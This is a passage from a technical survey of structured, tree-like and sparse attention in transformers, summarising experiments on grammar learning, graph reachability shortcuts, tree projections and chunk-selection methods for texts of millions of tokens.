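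The capitalisation result rests on eight cases, and a chart in the same paper shows smaller effects for it, −2.7% and −0.7%. The chart also shows that the control was sensitive to damage, since removing its entity heads lowered accuracy on "he" or "she" by 3.3%, more than any effect on that task in the other model. Kerce removed the same numbered heads from both models, but two separately trained networks may use different heads for the same task, which could explain part of the contrast.

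Scaling the entity heads gives more convincing evidence because it shows a trend instead of a single comparison. As Kerce increased the heads' attention from zero to 1.5 times its normal strength, the model's tendency to keep capitals rose smoothly, and it varied about four times as much as in the control. The experiments don't measure backup circuits directly. They also don't show how much the frozen stream and the gates contribute, because the control had both.

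### Proofs about the weights

Wen and colleagues studied bracket models whose first layer passes on only type and depth. They proved that matched pairs must cancel for such a model to predict optimally at every length, including lengths nobody has tested. Cancellation is also sufficient if the encodings are suitable and the final network is large enough. When they penalised models during training for changing a prediction after extra matched pairs, the models violated this condition less and did better on strings about 16 times as long as those in training.

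However, this condition allows many different attention patterns, including the uniform one, so a proof that the model's answers are right doesn't always show which path it computes along. Mohsenvand's proofs for trained pair layers come closer to showing this, because each of those layers amounts to a finite table that can be checked in full.

A hard mask also provably limits where information can travel. When the mask lets information cross only one edge per step, a node's state after $k$ steps can't depend on anything more than $k$ edges away, whatever the weights. This makes shortcuts unusually easy to detect.

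### A shortcut that the mask exposed

*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* used this fact to compare two ways of training its looped model for graph reachability. One graded only the answer after the last step. The other also graded the answers the model would have given after each earlier step, a common way to train deep iterative models. A number $\alpha$ sets the mixture for a run of $T$ steps:

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_T + \frac{\alpha}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_t$$

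After one step, the model can't have determined whether a path of 12 hops exists, so without a shortcut its answer is right half the time. The table gives averages over five runs, with states of 256 numbers.

| Grading | 12 hops, one step | 10 hops, enough steps | Training accuracy, averaged over steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step only ($\alpha = 0$) | 50.0% | 84% | 87.6% |
| Slight weight on every step ($\alpha = 0.1$) | 69.4% | 50% | 94.1% |
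| Equal weight on every step ($\alpha = 1$) | 65.4% | 51% | 96.9% |

The models graded at every step scored 65 to 69% where the mask blocks any real information about the path, so they must have used something else correlated with the answer. Chen suggests it was the density of the graph or the number of edges at the starting node, but didn't test which.

On a five-hop training problem, a model that follows the path can only guess in its early steps, and the loss penalises those guesses. Training therefore favours a rule of thumb that does better from the first step. Even when each early answer carried only 1.25% of the total weight (eight steps, $\alpha = 0.1$), accuracy at ten hops fell to chance in every run.

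A model graded only at the end solved one-hop problems in one step, so it could answer early when the information was available. Lack of practice at answering early therefore probably doesn't explain why models trained this way scored 50% after one step.

In the models graded at every step, a shortcut seems to have existed alongside the intended computation and limited the length of path they could follow. Chen concludes that these models abandoned the real procedure, but the averages don't quite support this. With enough steps, their accuracy averaged about 75% over tests of 6, 8, 10 and 12 hops. It was near 50% on the last two, so it must have been close to 100% on the first two, which means the models could still follow some paths longer than any in training. Widening the state from 128 to 384 numbers raised their average training accuracy from 94.7% to 98.3% but left their accuracy on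 longer paths at 75%. The same change raised the longer-path accuracy of the models graded only at the end from 75% to 87%.

Two differences may explain why a training signal at every layer helps in Kerce's model but does harm here. First, an early layer can often predict the next word of ordinary text legitimately, for example inside a fixed phrase, whereas the early steps on a long graph path have no legitimate basis for a prediction. In Kerce's model, 26% of predictions settled in the first two layers, compared with 5% in the control. Second, Kerce's result concerns how easily one can see what a head does, not whether the model has learned the right algorithm.

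### Measuring how tree-like a transformer is

We can also ask whether a transformer with no built-in tree computes as if it had one. In a strictly bottom-up tree, the state of a phrase depends only on the words inside it. In *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022) use this property to find the tree that best fits a trained model.

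The tree projection method computes each phrase's state twice, once within the full sentence and once with a mask that stops the phrase's words from attending to anything outside it. The distance between the two states measures how much the phrase's state depends on its context. The tree projection is the tree whose phrases have the smallest total distance, and the tree score is how much lower that total is than the average tree's.

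The sentence "old man slept" has two possible trees. Suppose the distance is 0.1 for "old man" and 0.4 for "man slept". The single words and the whole sentence belong to both trees, so they don't affect the result. The tree that groups "old man" has the smaller distance, and its score is the average of the two distances minus its own, 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15. Murty and colleagues prove that the smallest total distance is an upper limit on the error of the best tree-shaped network that approximates the transformer.

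They applied the method to eight transformer encoders trained on three tasks: turning sentences into logical formulas, carrying out nested operations on lists, and turning questions about US geography into database queries. Seven of the eight became more tree-like during training. On the first two tasks, the trees also moved closer to the correct ones.

An intervention supported the result. In six of the eight models, a word's state changed more when the researchers disturbed another word in its phrase than when they disturbed an equally distant word outside it. When the phrases came from random trees, this difference was small. The tree score also predicted accuracy on new combinations better than accuracy on familiar kinds of input did, on the two tasks where the researchers compared them.

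Training models to fill in missing words gave weaker results. Only two of five such models became more tree-like, and none of their trees moved towards the correct grammar, though the data sets were small. The method depends partly on known grammar, because the researchers used the correct trees to choose the layer at which the mask starts. It describes what the network computes, regardless of what its attention maps look like.

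Later work suggests a strictly bottom-up tree is too narrow a standard. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained ordinary transformers to predict the last token of sentences from an artificial grammar in which each symbol expands into two or three others. The best method for this task, the inside-outside algorithm, first builds candidate phrases from the bottom up, then uses the rest of the sentence to discard those that don't fit.

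The transformers learned in stages, and Parley could calculate the loss at each one. At first they used only the last few tokens, which wasn't enough to distinguish a group of three from a group of two after something else. For this grammar, the predicted loss is about 1.21 when the two are confused and 0.69 when they aren't, and the models' loss passed through both levels. At later stages, their predictions matched the best possible ones based on more and more of the grammar.

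Parley then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the grammar's hidden symbols from the token states. In networks of 6 and 12 layers, the probes could read the most abstract symbol from around the middle layers, and the later layers gradually improved the prediction. This resembles a pass up the tree followed by a pass down. But probes show only that the information is present. The low loss implies that the model uses distant context, but it may not do so through the states the probes read.

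If a transformer uses context to revise its representation of a phrase, that representation will depend on words outside the phrase. The model would then score as less tree-like on Murty and colleagues' measure, even if the tree guides every step of its computation.

### Inspecting a model's reasoning

A practical test for constrained models, taken from the reachability experiment, is to run one for too few steps and check whether it still beats guessing. The test works only if the designer knows how many steps the task needs and the mask strictly enforces them, and neither condition holds when a language model answers an ordinary question.

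For such models, Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop looking for a single true explanation and ask only whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour or lets someone change it. Kerce's scaling of the entity heads meets that standard for one narrow behaviour in a six-layer model trained on school texts. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods of this kind are enough to catch the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

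A model with cleanly separated parts is easier to inspect but could also be easier to break. Kerce notes that the overlapping circuits that hide a head's role may make a model more robust.

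## Can ordinary attention learn the same structure from data?

Building structure into attention may be unnecessary. An ordinary transformer has no built-in trees or paths, but it might learn them from the right data. If it does, a designer who imposes a structure gains little and risks choosing the wrong one. Researchers have studied this possibility most closely for grammar.

### Two rules that fit the same questions

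English turns a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. A learner could move the first auxiliary in the sentence (the linear rule) or the one that belongs to the main verb (the hierarchical rule). The hierarchical rule requires knowing how the words group into phrases.

| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| The boy does feed the cats that do sleep. | Does the boy feed the cats that do sleep? | Does the boy feed the cats that do sleep? |
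| The boy who doesn't sing does dance. | Doesn't the boy who sing does dance? | Does the boy who doesn't sing dance? |

In training, models form questions only from statements like the first, where both rules agree, but they practise copying statements of both kinds. Researchers then test them on forming questions from statements like the second, so only the question form is new. The score depends on the first word of the question. A model that follows the linear rule scores 0%, and one that picks at random among the four auxiliaries scores 25%.

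Until 2022, studies of this kind found that transformers and recurrent networks failed to learn the hierarchical rule. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), by the group that devised tree projections, reported that transformer language models learn the rule if training continues long after they have learned the training sentences, and that models of medium depth do best.

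Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, traced the difference to what the models learn to predict. A language model predicts every token from the ones before it. The first statement in the table has ten tokens, counting the full stop. With a marker that asks for a question and the ten tokens of the question itself, the sequence has 21 tokens, and the loss is

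$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=2}^{21} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

The earlier studies used sequence-to-sequence training, which keeps only the terms for the question, from $i = 12$ to 21. Ahuja and colleagues compared these two objectives and three others on up to five tasks. The tasks were forming questions in English and in German, turning active sentences into passive ones, and two tests of whether a verb agrees with its subject. They ran each combination five times from different random starts.

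Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the kinds of sentence they had seen in training. On the withheld kinds, only the models trained on language modelling did well on every task. They averaged about 76% on English questions and on changing verbs from past to present tense, and more on the other three tasks.

The next-best method after language modelling also processed text from left to right, but it was trained to predict only the output. In its best setting, with 12 layers, it averaged 60% on English questions, and three of its five runs were perfect. It matched language modelling on German questions and on passives. Learning to predict the input sentence therefore seems to help, but it isn't always necessary.

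### When a tree is the simpler explanation

A language model has to account for whole sentences, and a grammar with nested phrases may be the shortest way to do that. Ahuja and colleagues tested this idea by writing grammars by hand and scoring each one with Bayes' rule:

$$\log p(G \mid D) = \log p(G) + \log p(D \mid G) + \text{constant}$$

The first term is higher for a simpler grammar $G$, and the second is higher for a grammar that fits the data $D$ more closely. The researchers compared four grammars on one of the agreement tasks, using either 120 or 12 sentence patterns that both rules could explain. Scores closer to zero are better.

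| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 patterns | Fit, 120 patterns | Total, 120 patterns | Total, 12 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of memorised patterns | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any type of word can follow any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 patterns, the linear grammar fits slightly better than the hierarchical one but needs 63 rules instead of 38, so the hierarchical grammar is better overall. With only 12 patterns, the crude grammar in the last row is best, because there is too little variety to justify a more complex one.

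Accordingly, transformers trained on sentences built from the 120 patterns chose the hierarchically correct verb almost every time, while those trained on sentences from the 12 patterns chose it about half the time, which shows no preference for either rule.

The agreement is suggestive, but it comes from only two data sets for one task. The scores also depend on how well each grammar is written. When an automatic search simplified the hierarchical and linear grammars, the gap between their scores on the 120 patterns shrank from 229 to 67. Ahuja and colleagues claim only a correlation and do not address whether a transformer contains such a grammar.

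The researchers also examined the models by removing attention heads without changing any other weights. Partway through training, one model answered 30% of the withheld questions correctly. One subset of its heads scored 100% on those questions, while another scored 0% but remained perfect on familiar sentences. The model therefore contained one subset of heads that followed the hierarchical rule and another that followed the linear rule. The linear subset remained at the end of training, even in models that by then behaved mostly hierarchically. It disappeared only when the researchers added training examples that contradicted the linear rule.

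### Which sentences teach the hierarchical rule

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found that learning the hierarchical rule depends on centre-embedded sentences, in which a clause interrupts the main one, as "who doesn't sing" does in the second example above. A model can't rely on neighbouring words to connect "boy" with "does dance".

In the question task, centre-embedded sentences occur only among the statements that the model copies. When the researchers removed these sentences, none of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule, although every run was perfect on familiar questions. When the copied statements were all centre-embedded, most runs learned the rule, so the statements a model copied affected how it formed questions.

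Training on mixed data gave unstable results. In some runs, accuracy on the withheld questions swung throughout training, while accuracy on familiar ones stayed at 100%. In the runs that settled, accuracy on the withheld questions ended at either 0% or 100%. An average such as the 76% above can therefore combine runs that learned the rule completely with runs that didn't learn it at all.

Ordinary attention can learn a tree-like rule, but whether it does depends on the training sentences and partly on chance. A model's accuracy on familiar sentences doesn't show whether it has learned the rule. These experiments used artificial English with a tiny vocabulary (72 words in Qin and colleagues' models), so they show what is possible more than what happens in a large language model.

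### Supplying the grammar instead

A designer can avoid this uncertainty by giving the model the parse trees. In *Improving Compositional Generalization in Classification Tasks via Structure Annotations*, Kim, Ravikumar and colleagues (2021) had models judge whether a question and a database query meant the same thing when familiar parts appeared in new combinations. They used the two parse trees, joined at a shared root, as a hard mask that let tokens exchange information only along the branches.

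The score is the probability that a model ranks a random matching pair above a random non-matching one, so guessing gives 0.5. It rose from 0.887 without a mask to 0.906 with the tree mask. Adding links between names that occurred in both the question and the query raised it to 0.966, and labelling each link by type raised it to 0.972. With the labels and name links but no hard mask, the model scored only 0.882.

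Kim and colleagues stress that the mask with name links only removes connections that the unmasked model already had. But the remaining connections also encode which names correspond, and most of the gain came from them. The results are averages of two runs on development data, and the masked models took many more training steps. The method also needs a correct tree for every input.

Treeformer, which Patel and Flanigan (2022) introduced in *Forming Trees with Treeformers*, needs no parsed text. It builds a state for each phrase from word $i$ to word $j$ by trying every place $k$ to split the phrase in two:

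$$r_{ij} = \sum_{k=i}^{j-1} \beta_k\, W\,[\,r_{ik}\,;\, r_{k+1,j}\,]$$

The matrix $W$ combines the states of the two parts, and the learned weights $\beta_k$ determine how much each split counts. This resembles the pair states of the previous section, with the split corresponding to the middle item. For "old man slept", the model mixes the split after "old" with the split after "man", so it doesn't have to choose one tree. To save memory, it builds phrases of at most ten tokens.

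Adding Treeformer to a transformer raised its German-to-English translation score from 34.5 to 35.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Adding an ordinary layer instead, which took slightly more parameters, raised the score to 34.9, so the tree accounts for about half a point of the gain. BiBERT, which uses a pretrained language model, had already reached 38.6. On COGS, which tests new combinations of grammatical parts, Treeformer improved accuracy by 1.6 percentage points.

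Patel and Flanigan also added the module to ALBERT, a small pretrained transformer. Its score for judging whether sentences are grammatical rose from 56.4 to 61.5, but its average over five language tasks rose only from 85.0 to 85.7. They did not pretrain a large model with the module from the start.

### Keeping track of finished phrases

*Pushdown Layers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for models that write from left to right. The model keeps a number for each token so far, which counts the completed phrases that contain it. After "the dog is", the numbers are 1, 1, 0, because "the dog" is a finished phrase and "is" is not yet part of one. If the next word is "happy", the model joins it to "is" and then joins "is happy" to "the dog", so the numbers become 2, 2, 2, 2.

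Each number selects a learned vector $d_{kj}$, which the layer adds to the state of token $j$ before computing its key:

$$s_{kj} = (W_Q h_k) \cdot \big(W_K (h_j + d_{kj})\big)$$

The model can thus learn to attend less to the inside of a finished phrase, but no attention link is blocked. It can still use relations that don't follow the tree, such as a pronoun's reference to an earlier sentence.

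Murty and colleagues trained models on strings of brackets nested up to 10 deep and tested them on strings nested 15 to 50 deep. The pushdown model was far from a general solution, but it chose the right closing bracket 68.3% of the time, compared with 40.6% for an ordinary transformer. Both models were also trained to predict which brackets belong together, so this extra training signal doesn't explain the difference.

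On English, the pushdown models scored 5 to 13 points higher than ordinary transformers on grammar tests, with similar perplexity. In an experiment on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, they matched the ordinary models' grammar scores with a third to a fifth of the data. But a parser had to supply a tree for every training sentence. The pushdown layers also need more memory, because each earlier token has a different key for every token that attends to it.

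### Short windows when data are scarce

A much cruder constraint can also improve a model's grammar. In *Working Memory Constraints Scaffold Learning in Transformers under Data Scarcity*, Madhyastha and Adamcová (2026) limited small GPT-2 models to a window of four to nine tokens, a range taken from estimates of human short-term memory. They trained the models from scratch on 10 million or 100 million words, including children's books and transcribed speech. They then tested them on BLiMP, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair that differs slightly, so guessing scores 50%.

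| Test items | No window, 10M words | Window of 5, 10M words | No window, 100M words | Window of 5, 100M words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60.9% | 67.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Determiner and noun ("that chair") | 76.1% | 86.1% | 94.1% | 93.2% |
| Subject and verb | 56.0% | 62.3% | 72.6% | 75.7% |
| Words such as "ever" | 30.4% | 48.6% | 42.8% | 51.4% |
| Omitted words (ellipsis) | 45.3% | 51.2% | 78.1% | 69.2% |
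| Limits on moving phrases (islands) | 45.7% | 53.4% | 53.4% | 49.7% |

A window of five tokens still lets information travel across most sentences in GPT-2 small. Each layer can carry it back four tokens, so the 12 layers together can carry it back 48.

With 10 million words of training data, the window improved scores in every category in the table. Some of this gain came on words such as "ever", where the window only raised accuracy from far below chance to about chance. With 100 million words, the overall advantage fell from 6.7 points to 1.2, and the window lowered the ellipsis score by 8.9 points. The remaining advantage is uncertain. Windows of four, five and nine tokens beat the ordinary model at that scale, but a window of seven did worse, at 69.9%, for no obvious reason.

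Forgetting gradually seems to help too. In *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction*, Thamma and Heilbron (2026) weakened attention to older words and added a short buffer for the latest ones. Language learning improved across repeated runs and different amounts of training data. But their models predicted human reading times worse than the ordinary model did, whereas Madhyastha and Adamcová's constrained models predicted both reading times and brain responses better. Better grammar is therefore not good evidence that a model processes sentences as people do.

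A transformer can benefit from local attention while keeping global attention. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, Li and Cotterell (2026) found that models with both outperformed those with global attention alone, on artificial languages and natural text.

### Training graphs that suit the model's depth

The choice of training examples can partly replace a constraint for algorithms, too. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to decide which nodes of a graph are connected by a path. The models got nearly every graph completely right when tested on random 20-node graphs like those in training, but almost none when the graphs were made of two separate chains of ten nodes.

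The models had enough layers for these chains. Let $A$ be a table with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, and a 1 for each node with itself. In a simplified transformer that Ye and colleagues analyse, a layer can compute

$$(A A^{\top})\,A = A^3$$

The product in brackets is positive for two nodes whose neighbourhoods overlap, which means they are at most two edges apart. Multiplying by $A$ again extends this reach to three edges, and the next layer triples it. A model with $L$ layers can therefore handle paths of up to $3^L$ edges. With two layers the limit is nine edges, which is the length of the longest path in the chains.

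The failure comes from a shortcut based on the number of edges at each node. In random graphs, two nodes with many edges usually belong to the same connected group, so a model can guess "connected" for such pairs. The researchers prove that, if the numbering of the nodes makes no difference, each block of the simplified model's attention weights has the form

$$W = aI + bJ$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J$ is a matrix of ones. The first part compares neighbourhoods node by node, as above. The second gives $A J A^{\top}$, which for each pair of nodes is just the product of their edge counts.

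The training examples determine $a$ and $b$. The first part cannot connect nodes more than $3^L$ edges apart, so training can reduce the error on such a connected pair only by increasing $b$. Disconnected nodes with many edges lower $b$, because the shortcut wrongly links them. If connected nodes in most training graphs are at most $3^L$ edges apart, $b$ shrinks to zero and the model learns the procedure.

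Ye and colleagues therefore removed all training graphs with a shortest path of more than nine edges. With no change to the model, an ordinary two-layer transformer with softmax attention then generalised to the two chains. A few graphs beyond the model's limit did no harm, but the training set also needed graphs at that limit. A one-layer model, which can handle paths of three edges, learned paths of only two edges if the training set had no longer ones.

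Long paths can't be the whole explanation, though, because deeper models trained on the original data also failed. A third layer extends the reach to 27 edges, more than any path in a graph of 20 nodes can need. Such a model may instead have too few hard examples for its depth. The remedy also takes knowledge of the task. Instead of building that knowledge into the mask, the designer uses it to work out what the model can handle and choose training graphs to match.

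Training data sometimes determine the answer to a case they leave out. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes experiments with rules that set each cell in a row according to that cell and its neighbours. With one neighbour on each side there are eight possible patterns, and the researchers withheld one. A transformer reached 96.7% accuracy when it predicted an intermediate row and the training signal could pass back through that prediction. Accuracy was 65.5% when the signal couldn't pass back, and 63.1% without the intermediate prediction. The visible results over two steps were enough to determine the missing case, unlike in Ma and colleagues' two-bit parity task.

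### Writing out the steps

An ordinary transformer can also take more steps by writing intermediate results and reading them back. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) prove that this is enough to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape.

For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token with the new symbol, the direction to move along the tape, and the machine's new internal state. To read a square of the tape, it must look up the most recent token that records a write to that square. Nearest-match attention performs this kind of lookup directly. The softmax version needs a binary search spread over several layers, so its depth grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

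To prevent dispersion, the construction also uses larger queries and keys for longer texts. Like other proofs that use hand-built weights, this one doesn't show that training would find them.

Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers on Sudoku. The models learned to imitate a search program that fills in a square, continues, and goes back when it reaches a contradiction. One version wrote the whole search as a single text. The other stopped after every 512 tokens, summarised the current state of the search, and continued with only that summary in view.

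With summaries, six layers were enough to learn the procedure well. A model of the same size without summaries did badly on long searches, even within the 16,384 tokens that its training covered. Increasing its depth to eight layers solved this. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit made no visible difference.

A larger, 12-layer model with summaries trained only on puzzles that take at most 4,096 tokens. It solved 99.96% of 10,000 random test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest, which each take between 1 and 9 million tokens.

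This is strong evidence that a transformer with standard softmax attention can repeat a procedure far beyond its training length. However, the model didn't have to discover the procedure, because every training example showed it step by step. The summaries also restrict the flow of information. Each new segment can use the earlier search only through a short summary, so old text can't compete for attention, much as CRvNN deletes material it has finished with. The method works because the state of a Sudoku search takes up about the same space however long the search has lasted. A task that requires storing more and more facts wouldn't have this advantage.

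### What frontier models achieve

Large general-purpose models already solve many nested and chained problems by writing out their reasoning. Ye and colleagues cite 2024 work in which the best language models were almost perfect at determining connectivity in small graphs. More recently, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of Mohsenvand's algorithm problems, and GPT-5 beat his pair-layer system on family stories.

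These results weaken the claim that such tasks need a specialised design. They don't settle whether all-to-all attention is enough, because the tests examine only the models' outputs, not which kinds of attention they use. GPT-6 Astra's long written answers also take far more computation than the pair layer does. But the general model needed no new architecture or training for each algorithm, which is a big advantage when the problems aren't known in advance.

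### Gains that more data can replace

Some constraints work like a larger training set. The pushdown layers helped as much as three to five times more text would have. The five-token window helped less than ten times more text did, since the ordinary model scored higher with 100 million words (71.1%) than the windowed one did with 10 million (67.6%). Needing less text is useful for a language with few written sources, but it matters less to a developer who can collect more. Madhyastha and Adamcová make no claim about models that train on trillions of tokens.

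In other cases, more data of the same kind would be unlikely to help. The models that formed questions by the linear rule were already perfect on their training sentences, and Ye and colleagues' first models were nearly perfect on random graphs, so similar examples would have left little error to correct. The models needed different examples, such as centre-embedded sentences or graphs they had the capacity to solve. A very large collection of text may include such examples by chance, but for an unfamiliar algorithm someone may have to supply them deliberately.

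Direct evidence at scale is scarce. The best so far comes from Tan and colleagues' stick-breaking models, which were trained on more than a trillion tokens. Their advantage on ordinary benchmarks was small, but one of them still retrieved hidden facts well at four times the training length, while its softmax counterpart no longer did. It isn't clear that training on more text of the original length would have closed that gap, because such text contains neither the longer distances nor the larger number of competing tokens.

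## Does selecting a few tokens help models read longer texts?

There is now fairly good evidence that sparse attention can let a model handle texts far longer than any it was trained on, as well as saving computation, but the result depends heavily on how the model finds the relevant tokens. A model that reads only a few thousand tokens at a time has about as many tokens competing for its attention in a book as in an article. If it can find the right ones, this limits how thinly its attention spreads, and with suitable position numbering it also avoids positions it never saw in training.

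### Choosing which chunks to read

The usual method has four steps:

1. Cut the preceding text into chunks, for example of 64 tokens.
2. Summarise each chunk in a single vector.
3. Score every summary against the query of the current token.
4. Run ordinary softmax attention over the tokens in the highest-scoring chunks, for example the best eight.

The model summarises each chunk only once, but it repeats steps 3 and 4 for every new token. With 128,000 tokens of context, it compares the query with 2,000 summaries and then reads 512 tokens, whereas all-to-all attention would read all 128,000.

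Good summaries are hard to make. As Leng and colleagues explain, a chunk's score should ideally reflect the total weight that its tokens would receive under all-to-all attention, which is proportional to

$$\sum_{j \in \text{chunk}} e^{s_j}$$

where $s_j$ is the score of token $j$. The simplest summary is the average of the chunk's keys, but an average can hide one important token. Suppose that one token in a chunk scores 10 and the other 63 score 0. The average key then scores only 0.16. A chunk whose 64 tokens all score 1 has an average of 1 and wins, although softmax would give the first chunk about 127 times as much weight.

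Another option is to score every token separately, using a calculation that needs less compute than full attention. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, a small component called an indexer gives each earlier token a rough score, and the model then applies full attention only to the few with the highest scores. Scoring tokens separately keeps an important one from being lost in an average, but the indexer has more work to do as the text gets longer. According to NVIDIA's *Co-Designing Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Inference* (2026), indexing and selection take 47% of the time a layer of DeepSeek V3.2 needs to process a 128,000-token prompt, while attention over the selected tokens takes 24%.

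At ten million tokens, searching for the tokens to select takes 98% of the computing time in one attention layer of Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash. The figure comes from 机器之心's *千万token下，比DeepSeek式稀疏注意力再快22倍* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press.

### Searching through several levels

A model can shorten the search by summarising the summaries. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarises every 16 neighbouring tokens in one node, every 16 nodes in a parent, and so on. The search starts at the top of this tree, keeps the 256 best nodes at each level and looks only at their children, so no level has more than 4,096 candidates. Two levels of summaries are enough for a million tokens, and each further level allows 16 times as much text.

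The table shows how many items each method examines for one new token. The chunk method uses the sizes given above.

| Method | Growth with text length $n$ | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-all attention | $n$ | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Indexer that scores every token | $n$, but cheaper per token | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| One level of chunks | $n/64 + 512$ | 16,137 | 156,762 |
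| Tree | $\log n$ | at most 12,288 | at most 16,384 |

The tree therefore saves little compared with large chunks until texts are longer than a million tokens. Wang and colleagues also tested a version with one level of summaries, each covering 16 tokens. The full tree was 1.1 times as fast as this version at 131,000 tokens and 1.9 times as fast at 2 million.

In a tree search, a wrong choice near the top rules out everything beneath it. Recursive Sparse Attention reduces this risk by including the summaries of rejected nodes in the final softmax, so the model still has a rough version of the text it skips. Without these summaries, the average score on long tests fell from 72.3 to 70.4.

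Latent Sparse Attention, which 机器之心 describes, groups tokens by how similar their keys are rather than by position, so passages on the same topic can share a group even if they are far apart. At ten million tokens, it processed one attention layer 22.7 times as fast as GLM-5.3-Flash's own sparse attention. The whole model started answering only 2.2 times as fast, because its other layers took as long as before. *LongCat Recall Sparse Attention* (Zhang, 2026) groups similar keys within separate stretches of text, which avoids regrouping old tokens as new ones arrive. At about a million tokens, it selected tokens 4.7 times as fast as DSA.

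### Adding selection to a finished model

Leng and colleagues trained their models with chunk selection from the start. *Hierarchical Global Attention* (Woernle, Fedosov and Grinenko, 2026) instead adds selection to Qwen3-30B, an already trained model with all-to-all attention, without further training. The method averages the model's existing keys to summarise chunks of 64 tokens and smaller groups within them. The model always attends to the beginning of the text and the most recent tokens.

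When Qwen3-30B read only about 3% of a 65,536-token text, its prediction loss rose only from 2.243 to 2.258. As with stick-breaking models, however, good prediction is weak evidence that a model uses distant text. The model also found a hidden fact at all three depths tested, but three cases are too few to estimate its reliability. Qwen3-30B already supports 262,000 tokens, so neither test used texts longer than it was trained to handle.

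The practical gain was that the model could run on a graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory, because the keys and values of old tokens stayed in the computer's main memory. However, the model took 16 to 22 minutes to begin each answer.

Mao, Li and Fox (2026), in *Simplified Sparse Attention via Gist Tokens*, continued training existing models to write their own summaries. They inserted a gist token after each chunk of text and used a mask that let later tokens get information from the chunk only through its gist. To predict the later text well, the model had to store the chunk's important content in the gist. In use, the model selects chunks by their gists, then attends to the original tokens of those chunks. Gists of gists add further levels of summary.

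Mao and colleagues tested a model with 1 billion parameters on questions about several documents, most of them irrelevant. After general training on text, the model averaged 33.7 with gists and 27.1 with all-to-all attention. After further training on questions and answers, all-to-all attention did better, averaging 57.8 against 53.4 for gists. Selection probably helped at first by filtering out the irrelevant documents, which all-to-all attention could also learn to do from suitable examples.

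### From 4,000 tokens to 32 million

Leng and colleagues' best chunk-selecting model, which has about 240 million parameters, averaged 79.8% at 32 million tokens. That is about 8,000 times its training length, and the score is only six points lower than at 128,000 tokens. The model's lower layers attend only to a window of 512 tokens, and its upper layers also attend to eight selected chunks of 64 tokens each. The researchers fine-tuned it on the kinds of task in the test, so the result shows only that it can handle much longer versions of familiar tasks.

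They varied three parts of the design:

- **An encoder**, a small transformer that processes each chunk again before the model stores it.
- **A summary token**, an extra token in the encoder whose output becomes the chunk's summary. Without it, the summary is an average.
- **A bypass**, which changes how retrieved information enters a token's state.

If $x$ is the state, $H(x)$ the retrieved information and $M$ the feedforward network, a standard layer computes $x + H(x) + M(x + H(x))$. The bypass removes the middle term:

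$$x_{\text{out}} = x + M(x + H(x))$$

Retrieved information then has to pass through the feedforward network, which can adapt it to the current layer. The table gives percentage accuracy at 32 million tokens. Any encoder used has two layers.

| Parts included | One hidden fact | Two of six hidden facts | Chain of variables | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| Bypass | 82 | 31 | 3 | 39 |
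| Encoder | 67 | 43 | 71 | 60 |
| Encoder + summary token | 82 | 25 | 62 | 56 |
| Encoder + bypass | 82 | 66 | 42 | 63 |
| All three | 82 | 69 | 89 | 80 |

A model can find a single fact with few of these parts, but without the encoder it fails almost completely at following a chain of variables. The parts also depend on one another. With a one-layer encoder, adding only the summary token lowered the average from 54% to 36%, and adding only the bypass lowered it to 38%, but adding both raised it to 75%. The evidence is therefore stronger for the combination than for any single part. The percentages suggest that each task had fewer than 100 test cases at this length, so small differences mean little.

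At 8 million tokens, most of the weaker versions still had the right chunk among the eight they selected, so missing it usually wasn't why they failed. The better versions gave that chunk more weight and made better use of its content.

Training a model to be selective also seems to matter. A training text of 4,000 tokens has only about 64 chunks, so a model allowed to read 64 chunks hardly has to choose. Such a model scored slightly higher than the eight-chunk model at a million tokens (88.5% against 85.8%) but lower at 32 million (69.7% against 79.8%). Longer training texts helped only up to a point. A model trained on texts of 8,000 tokens scored 89.5% at a million tokens and 61.7% at 32 million.

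The model also needs to choose its chunks again for every token. When it kept the same chunks for eight tokens at a time, accuracy at 128,000 tokens with two hidden facts fell from 76% to 6%. With one hidden fact, accuracy rose slightly.

### Recursive Sparse Attention against other methods

Wang and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. They first trained a small network to form the tree's summaries. Its target was the attention weight that the original model gave to the text under each node. They then trained the model itself to work with the tree. The two stages used 620 million tokens in total, from texts of at most 32,000 tokens each.

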